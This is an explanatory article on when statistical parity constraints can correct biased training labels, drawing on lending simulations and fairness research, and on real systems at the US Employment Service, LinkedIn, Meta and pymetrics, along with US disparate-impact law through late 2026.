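Suppose a lender has 600 applicants in group 1 and 400 in group 2, the protected group, and half of each group would repay. The lender's staff wrongly record a fifth of the 200 good borrowers in group 2 as defaulters, so the recorded base rates are 50% and 40%. A model that copies the records approves 300 people in group 1 and 160 in group 2. Parity at a 50% approval rate then requires 40 more approvals in group 2.

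| Decisions | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | 100% | 96% |
| Parity, adding the 40 misrecorded people | 96% | 100% |
| Parity, adding 40 recorded defaulters at random | 96% | 93.3% |

Parity raises true accuracy by 4 points if the lender adds the misrecorded people and lowers it by 2.7 points if it adds people at random. Measured against the records, accuracy would fall by 4 points in both cases. Parity raises true accuracy only if more than half of the people added would repay, so the model must be able to tell misrecorded borrowers from real defaulters.

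Models can often do this when the staff's mistakes affect good borrowers at random. For example, applicants' chances of repaying might range evenly from 10% to 90% in both groups. In group 2, the chances estimated from the records would then be four fifths of the true chances, so an applicant with a 60% chance would appear to have a 48% chance. The order of applicants within group 2 would stay the same, but too few would pass a 50% threshold.

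| Rule | Selection rates (group 1, group 2) | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate by the records | 50%, 34.4% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| Most accurate by the records, at parity | 44.6%, 44.6% | 68.6% | 69.8% |
| Most accurate by the true outcomes | 50%, 50% | 68.4% | 70.0% |

Parity appears to lower accuracy by 0.4 points when scored against the biased records, but it raises accuracy by about half a point when scored against the true outcomes. It is still less accurate than the best possible rule because the biased records influence the common selection rate.

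The bias in this example lowers true accuracy by less than a point, so parity can restore little accuracy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found similarly small effects for models without a parity constraint. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in Adult lowered balanced accuracy by about one point, and flipping all of them lowered it by about four. The loss is limited because women are only about 15% of the high earners in Adult. On Compas, with groups defined by race, flipping 20% made almost no difference, but flipping all of them lowered a logistic regression's balanced accuracy from 67% to 55%.

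### Adding bias to clean data

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated artificial data in which the true label was independent of the group, then changed some labels to the protected group's disadvantage. They also used Compas, treating its records of reoffending as the truth and adding label bias to them. They made a second version of Compas by dropping some cases so that the groups had equal base rates.

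The simulations compared an ordinary classifier with three that aim for parity. The first of these used reweighing, the second penalised the gap between the groups' average scores in the training data, and the third applied the same penalty to a large set of unlabelled cases. The measure of prediction quality was F1, which combines the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Each result is an average over ten datasets or random splits.

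The fairer classifiers scored higher than the ordinary one on the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias, although they sometimes scored lower on the biased labels. On the version of Compas with unequal base rates, enforcing parity lowered the score on the true labels until the label bias was severe, and then raised it.

Wick and colleagues then kept label bias at 20% and removed positive cases of the protected group from the training data. This introduced selection bias, because the sample no longer represented the population, even though the remaining labels were no worse than before. Reweighing and the penalty on training data overcompensated by selecting the protected group at a higher rate than the other group, and their scores fell on both sets of labels. The penalty on unlabelled cases kept the selection ratio close to one, because those cases still represented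 the population.

The NeurIPS (2019) conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with the experiments. The size of the results depends on the artificial bias, so their direction is more informative.

### Missing people and wrong labels

A small example shows how the overcompensation arises. Group 2 has 200 people, 100 of whom would repay, but half of these good borrowers are missing from the training data, which leaves 150 people, 50 of them good. In the training data, a rule that approves exactly the good borrowers selects half of group 1 but a third of group 2, so it fails the parity test. To select half of the 150, the lender must also approve 25 of the 100 defaulters. In the whole population, the resulting rule approves all 100 good borrowers and 25 defaulters, or 62.5% of group 2.

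*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) uses this case to show that parity can fail even when every remaining label is correct. Equal opportunity doesn't have this problem, because the perfect rule approves all the good borrowers in both groups, however many are missing.

Their main theorem covers a more general model. The best possible rule approves the same share of each group, and its predictions are wrong at random with the same probability η in both. A biased process then removes some cases from group 2 and records some of its positives as negatives. An ordinary learner trained on the resulting data may refuse the whole group. For example, if η is one third, two thirds of the people whom the best rule approves have a positive outcome. If two thirds of those positives then disappear from the group 2 data, negatives outnumber positives by three to two among the people the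 rule would approve, and refusing everybody in group 2 looks more accurate than following the rule.

Equal opportunity prevents this because the learner would also have to refuse everybody in group 1, where the labels are sound. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if group 1 is large enough and η is small enough. For example, it works for any η below one third when group 2 is at most a quarter of the population. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of the data, provided that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity and a robustness condition.

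Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong instead of missing, but their own model implies otherwise. Changing a label doesn't change anyone's features, so the best rule still approves the same share of each group in the biased data. If ν is the share of group 2's positives that the staff misrecord and r is group 2's share of the population, their error formulas give the same condition for recovery under parity as under equal opportunity:

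(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

This agrees with the experiments of Wick and colleagues, in which parity corrected label bias but overcompensated for selection bias.

Conversely, equalized odds can correct for missing positives but not for wrong labels, because every misrecorded borrower the lender approves counts as a false positive in group 2. In *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) nevertheless match equalized odds to biased decisions and parity to biased features. They assume that people with the same recorded label have the same distribution of features in both groups, whereas Blum and Stangl assume that labelling mistakes are unrelated to features among people with the same true outcome.

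Reweighting can also correct for wrong labels. In the first example, Blum and Stangl's formula gives each recorded repayer in group 2 a weight of 1.5, which leads the lender to choose the most accurate rule in the second table. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly treats the observed labels as a biased version of unknown true labels and uses weights to correct for the bias.

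### When the groups really differ

Suppose the true base rates are 50% and 40%, and the staff again misrecord a fifth of group 2's good borrowers, so that group's recorded rate is 32%. To reach parity at 50%, the lender must approve 72 more people in group 2 than it would by copying the records, and at most 32 of them would repay. Even if the lender finds all 32, true accuracy falls from 96.8% to 96%. For a model that copies the records, raising the protected group's rate to parity can improve true accuracy only if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap.

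Equal opportunity can do better. Suppose the true base rates are 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, and the staff wrongly record a default for a random 60% of group 2's 120 good borrowers. The lender can distinguish this type of borrower from others in its data, but can't tell which of them the staff misrecorded. Most people of this type in group 2 have a recorded default, so the unconstrained lender refuses them all.

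| Constraint | Selection rates (group 1, group 2) | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 0% | 95.2% | 88% |
| Parity | 50%, 50% | 84.8% | 92% |
| Equal opportunity | 50%, 30% | 92.8% | 100% |

Parity improves on the unconstrained rule but overcorrects, approving 80 people who will default. If the staff had misrecorded only a fifth, the unconstrained lender would have made no mistakes, and parity would have lowered true accuracy by 8 points. Equal opportunity leads to the correct decisions here because the lender can identify the good borrowers. With less informative data, the most accurate rule may violate equal opportunity.

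### Noisy features and double labels

Records can also be correct but less informative about one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity to noisier features for one group, not to false labels. They prove that if a fair classifier is less accurate than possible on the given data, there are "ideal" distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. The proof doesn't show that the real population follows one of these distributions. Parity can't supply the missing information, and in the earlier example of a lender with useful credit histories for only one group, it lowered accuracy even though the base rates were equal. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting more features reduces the trade-off.

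*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains the findings of Wick and colleagues mathematically by matching types of bias to measures of fairness. It also shows that minimising an unfairness measure doesn't always produce the fairest possible distribution.

A few datasets include both biased and unbiased labels, so researchers don't have to add the bias themselves. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes one such dataset on school performance. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate on those labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones, averaged over five random splits. The methods that looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the unbiased labels. This is stronger evidence than results from artificially biased labels, but it comes from one dataset.

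### How loans change the borrowers

Even true outcomes at the time of a decision don't show what the decision does to people. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected change from a loan is

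75 × chance of repaying − 150 × chance of defaulting

which is positive if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan only wants borrowers with a chance above 80%. It therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help on average, and parity can help by making it approve them. But parity can also go too far.

In one example, a protected group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank approves those most likely to repay first.

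| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20%, without a constraint | +10.5 points |
| 40% | +14.3 points |
| 60% | +6.8 points |
| 90% | −4.5 points |

Parity helps this group if the common selection rate is between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, the group gains less than it would have without parity, and above 78% its average score falls.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 2003 credit scores of black and white Americans, with black people making up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the average score of black applicants, while equal opportunity gave them about the same result as no constraint. When a default cost ten times as much, neither parity nor equal opportunity lowered their average score. A stricter bank approves fewer white applicants, so it doesn't need to approve as many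 black applicants to reach parity.

The danger is greater when the protected group is small, because changing that group's selection rate then costs the bank less than changing the majority's. Equal opportunity isn't always safer, and can even make the bank lend less to the protected group than it would without a constraint. Parity never does this if the protected group starts with the lower selection rate.

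Measurement error strengthens the case for parity. If the bank underestimated the group in the table and approved only 10% of it, parity would be an improvement at any approval rate up to 64%, instead of 50%. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the protected group's average score directly while limiting lost profit, which requires a reliable model of how loans affect people.

### Facing the changed population

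Liu and colleagues follow the borrowers for one round, while *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated lending with nearly the same credit data and reaches a more favourable result. Parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but eventually both groups were better off than at the start. The two results are compatible because the simulations cover different periods and use different rules for how people change.

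Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether a lender might choose a fairer rule if it could see the population that each rule produces. They simulated 500,000 applicants, using the same kind of credit data, and gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 against the lender's losses. They chose each rule on the original population and then tested it on the applicants after their scores had changed. Repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50.

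One version of fairness aimed to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Under this version, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight was better for either the lender or the worse-off group and at least as good for the other. With the higher weight, Black applicants whom the lender had narrowly refused before could repay loans and become better customers. When repayment raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, every weight below 0.27 was a poor choice.

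The version that reduced the parity gap didn't bring this benefit because, unlike the other version, it levelled down by also raising the threshold for white applicants, which parity permits. At a weight near 0.4, their threshold rose from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more on white applicants, the larger group, than it gained on black applicants, and its later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

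Valdrighi and colleagues also found that accuracy can rise because people become worse off. In an extreme test, scores could change only by falling after a default. Giving more weight to fairness lowered black applicants' chances of repaying but improved the lender's accuracy. A lender is right only half the time about a person with a 50% chance of repaying. If a default lowers that chance to 10%, the lender will be right 90% of the time to refuse the next loan. A measure that counted only the results of approved loans showed no improvement.

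### Finding the bias in real data

A simulation can show that parity can raise true accuracy and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions occur, because the analyst chooses the bias. Wick and colleagues built equal groups into their artificial data and say that their conclusions may not apply where this assumption fails. They also treat recorded reoffending as the truth in their experiments on Compas, although they note that the records cover only two years and miss undetected crimes.

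Recorded base rates alone can't reveal the bias. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is truly positive. In group 2, labellers misrecord half of the positives as negatives, and two thirds of the true negatives are missing from the data. Of every 100 people in group 2, 50 remain, and an average of 12.5 of them are labelled positive. The group's recorded rate is therefore still a quarter, the same as group 1's.

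To estimate the bias, a lender would need a second measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the same staff. It could ask independent reviewers who don't know each person's group to check a random sample of payment histories. This would show how many good borrowers the staff had misrecorded and whether the mistakes were random, but it wouldn't cover applicants who never got a loan. To learn about them, the lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this could harm those who default.

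## Evidence from hiring, lending and advertising

Most organisations that deal with selection rates only measure them. A few have built systems that make the rates equal or nearly equal across groups. The best documented are a US government employment test, LinkedIn's search for job candidates and Meta's delivery of adverts. In lending, the public record consists mainly of rules and lawsuits. Experiments on stored datasets compare accuracy against true outcomes with and without the constraint. None of these systems has such a comparison, so any loss in performance has to be judged by other measures.

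### Ranking test takers within their group

From 1981, the US Employment Service, a network of public job centres, promoted the General Aptitude Test Battery for deciding whom to refer to employers. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower on average than white applicants, so ranking by raw scores would have sent few of them to employers. Staff instead converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or everybody else). An office that referred everyone above a certain percentile therefore selected about the same share of each group. The shares were only approximately equal because the percentiles came from national samples, and local applicants could differ from those samples.

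The Justice Department objected in 1986 that adjusting the scores discriminated against white applicants, and the National Research Council set up a committee to study the test. Its report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, put the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at about 0.3. Because the test predicts performance only weakly, many people who would do a job well get low scores. If one group has lower scores on average, a larger share of its good workers falls below the cutoff. The committee therefore recommended that the service keep adjusting scores.

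Those two figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. The estimate assumes that 80% of applicants are white and 20% are black, that an office refers the top 20%, and that a given score predicts the same job performance in both groups. The last column compares the people referred with a random selection of applicants.

| Ranking | White applicants referred | Black applicants referred | Gain in average job performance |
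|---|---|---|---|
| By raw score | 23.9% | 4.4% | 0.45 standard deviations |
| Within each group | 20% | 20% | 0.42 standard deviations |

Employers would keep about 94% of the benefit of testing. The loss is small because the test predicts so little. If the correlation were 0.6, the loss would be twice as large.

Congress nevertheless ended the practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoff scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Critics objected less to the loss of accuracy than to the unequal treatment of individuals. When the group averages differed by one standard deviation, a score equal to the white average put a white applicant at the 50th percentile of their group and a black applicant at the 84th percentile of theirs. For job tests, the Act rules out separate group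 thresholds, which are provably the most accurate way to reach parity.

### Representative search results at LinkedIn

Recruiters use LinkedIn to search for members who match criteria such as a job title and a location, and a model ranks the matches. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, describe a program that reorders the results by gender:

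1. It computes each gender's share of all the members who match the search.
2. At each position in the list, it checks whether either gender has fewer places so far than its share, rounded down.
3. If so, it picks the highest-ranked remaining person of that gender.
4. Otherwise, it picks the highest-ranked remaining person whose gender has not yet reached its share, rounded up.

If 600 men and 400 women match a search, the first 25 results contain 15 men and 10 women, which is 2.5% of each group. The method therefore produces nearly equal selection rates wherever the recruiter stops reading. It differs from statistical parity for a classifier because it ranks people instead of accepting or rejecting them, and the person in first place gets more attention than the person in 25th. It also equalises rates only among members who match the search, which makes it a form of conditional parity with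 the search criteria as the legitimate factors. If women are less likely than men to list the job title a recruiter searches for, the search excludes a larger share of them before the reordering starts.

In LinkedIn's live test on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of the product. In a test this large, the lack of a significant change is good evidence against a large loss of business. It is weaker evidence about candidates' quality, because recruiters can message people who would be bad at the job.

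### Who sees an advert

Meta's automated auctions decide which users see an advert for a flat, even if the landlord is happy for anyone in the city to see it. In June 2022, Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging discrimination in housing adverts. In January 2023, it introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing adverts, which it later extended to job and credit adverts.

The system compares each group's share of an advert's views with its share of the eligible audience, the users whom the advertiser's choices allow to see it. Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that when these shares differ, a learning program changes the advert's bids in later auctions to bring them closer. The settlement's target for the end of 2023 was a difference of at most 10% for sex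 on 91.7% of housing adverts and for estimated race on 81.0%.

This is also related to parity. If the shares match, each group gets the same number of views per eligible person. But one person can see an advert several times, so the proportion of people who see it at least once may still differ between groups. Seeing a job advert also gives someone only a chance to apply, not a favourable decision.

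Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system from outside by buying real adverts (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). The system reduced the differences between groups, but it raised the price advertisers paid per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative that the researchers designed reached more people in every group for less money, which suggests that much of the extra cost came from Meta's method rather than from the goal of reducing the differences.

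They also criticise the settlement for counting views and allowing levelling down. Suppose half the eligible audience are women and an advert has 6,000 views by men and 4,000 by women. Meta could move 1,000 views from men to women, cut 2,000 views by men, or show the advert 2,000 more times to women who have already seen it. All three remove the difference, but only the first is likely to inform more women.

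### The four-fifths rule in US law

In 1971, a California panel framed the 80% test, which only measures selection rates. Federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under these guidelines, a selection ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of "adverse impact", a substantial disadvantage for a group, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can defend a selection test by showing that it is related to the job, usually with a validation study, which checks whether scores predict performance.

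Auditors often check as well that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If q₁ and q₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants and p the selection rate of both groups together, they compute

z = (q₁ − q₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and treat a value of 1.96 or more as significant. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.1, so both conditions for adverse impact hold. If it selects 30 of 50 men and 22 of 50 women, the ratio is slightly lower, at 0.73, but z is only 1.6.

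New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compute selection ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, and to publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while reporting a very low one. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect.

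### Tools that pass on average and fail job by job

The guidelines apply to each job separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. It uses data on about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each position turns the results into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and applicants without a recommendation are unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

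Pymetrics is one of the firms that try to enforce equal rates, aiming to remove adverse impact from every model it builds. Outside researchers paid by Pymetrics inspected seven models and found that the training process included a constraint against adverse impact. The table shows the results for applicants who reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
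| Selection ratio, relative to white applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Same, after a correction for many tests | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The positions easily pass the four-fifths rule as a group, but about one in ten has adverse impact against black applicants when tested individually, even after correcting for the failures expected by chance among hundreds of tests. The positions with adverse impact received 26% of all applications from black people, and 31% of black applicants applied to at least one of them.

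Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from black people to these positions would have succeeded at the rate of the most selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Closing the gap between black and white applicants across all positions combined would take only about 9,000 extra recommendations, so better results elsewhere must offset part of the shortfall. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced.

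Grouping similar jobs together can still hide disparities. In computing and mathematical jobs, black applicants had an overall ratio of 0.81, just above the threshold, but 17% of the positions failed after the correction. The disparity remained visible in the total only in architecture and engineering. New York's guidance nevertheless lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them all, as Fortune (2026) also reported. An audit done this way could have missed all the disparities that the study found.

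The researchers don't yet know why the disparities arise, according to Stanford University (2026). One possibility is that pymetrics balanced its models on people who differed from the eventual applicants. Experiments with shifting base rates have shown that a constraint that holds in the training data can fail in a new population. The true number of affected positions is probably higher than the number in the table, since 60% of applicants did not report their race and the tests leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

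Even if every position recommended groups at equal rates, some people could still be rejected everywhere, and comparing group averages would not detect this. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than if the decisions were independent. Because one vendor scores the same game results for many employers, a person rejected by one model is more likely to be rejected by the next. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

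### US policy in December 2026

The federal government is now withdrawing from disparate-impact liability, the idea behind the four-fifths rule. Under this liability, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority and to eliminate this liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281).

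In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the main federal law against discrimination at work. The opinion concludes that the validation study rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unlawful. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer would only have to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice caused the unequal outcomes and name an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less disparity.

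The 1978 guidelines may soon be rescinded. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review by October 2026. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending employers' duty to report on the make-up of their workforce. Those reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they help officials decide which employers to examine.

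Similar changes are under way in credit and housing:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in August 2026 that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. The vote was 2–0, and the FTC also loosened parts of three earlier settlements. It will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in its rules on equal access to credit. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October, as reported by Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.
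- The housing department proposed in January to rescind its rules on disparate impact. If it does, courts will have to decide without them when such claims are valid, as Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and neither an agency nor the president can remove it, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. Workers can still bring their own suits, and state laws still apply. In one suit, job seeker Derek Mobley says that the software company Workday's screening tools shut him out of more than 100 jobs. The judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. A firm that stopped measuring its selection rates because of the new federal policy would therefore be taking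 a risk.

The Supreme Court may change the law further. On 19 October it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a challenge to a school board's admissions policy. The question is whether people who call a neutral-looking policy racially discriminatory must show that their group did worse than its share of the applicant pool. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants and a new policy cuts its share of places from 60% to 45%. Its members still have a higher selection rate than everybody else, although they have lost a quarter of their places. If the Court requires a comparison with the applicant pool, their challenge would fail. The school board's brief isn't due until January 2027, and a ruling about school admissions may not settle the law on employment.

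### Measuring a gap and closing it

US employment law encouraged employers to measure parity gaps, which changes nobody's result. From 1991, it prohibited them from closing a gap on a test by setting separate thresholds, which changes some people's results because of their group. An employer that finds a selection-rate ratio of 0.7 therefore can't add points to some applicants' scores. It can show that the test is related to the job, or replace it for everyone with one that predicts as well and has a smaller gap.

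An employer also cannot always discard a test's results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city had illegally discriminated by refusing to promote white firefighters after black and Hispanic candidates failed the test at disproportionately high rates. The city had refused in order to avoid a disparate-impact suit.

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* generalises from this conflict. It argues that nearly every practice affects groups differently, that the business-necessity defence gives little protection, and that the only reliable way to avoid being sued is to balance outcomes by race. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, counters in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only unjustified disparities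 and protects people of every race and sex.

Burrows and the FTC can both be partly right, because Burrows correctly describes the legal rule while the FTC makes a claim about incentives. A validation study costs money and may fail, whereas a vendor can cheaply add a fairness constraint to its training program. Pymetrics constrained its models, which fits the FTC's account. But many of its positions still had adverse impact and employers used the tool anyway, so the threat of liability evidently did not force everyone into strict balancing.

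A constraint applied during training falls between measuring and adjusting. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, and everyone faces the same threshold. But the developer used group membership to choose the model, and a model without access to the group can learn to infer it from other features. It is unclear whether such a model alters test results "on the basis of" race under the 1991 Act, which was written for paper tests.

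Gaps in lending are hard to measure because most lenders outside the mortgage market don't record race. Regulators have often estimated it from a borrower's surname and neighbourhood, and Meta used a similar method for its adverts. The FTC objects that this method has high error rates for minorities. Random errors usually make a gap look smaller. If the true approval rates are 60% and 40% and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, the measured rates are 56% and 44%, so a 20-point gap appears as 12 points. Errors related to approval, for instance because both depend on the neighbourhood, could make the gap look smaller or larger.

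### Applicants whom nobody follows up

To calculate an accuracy cost, a firm would need to know how the people it turned away would have performed. The studies of the aptitude test compared scores with ratings of people who already had jobs. LinkedIn counted messages, and the evaluation of Meta's system measured reach and price. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predict it, so they can't say how many of the 11,513 additional recommendations would have gone to people suited to the job.

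That question could not be answered from Pymetrics' own training data. For each position, the positive examples are at least 50 of the employer's current employees, and the negative examples are random profiles from Pymetrics' database. A model that is accurate on these data identifies people who resemble the current employees. That is useful to the employer only if those employees are better at the job than the people it never hired.

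Lawsuits occasionally reveal what happened to rejected applicants. In 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to employ because of a test. Burrows recounts that the company had no evidence that the test was related to driving, and that many of the women had already done the work successfully. Replacing the test could have both narrowed the gap between men's and women's hiring rates and improved the selection of drivers. The case provides little evidence about tests that do predict performance, where equal hiring rates are more likely to reduce accuracy.

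Firms have little reason to publish better evidence. A company that reported its accuracy with and without a fairness constraint could give plaintiffs the workable alternative they need to win. Unusually, Pymetrics let independent researchers use its data under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.
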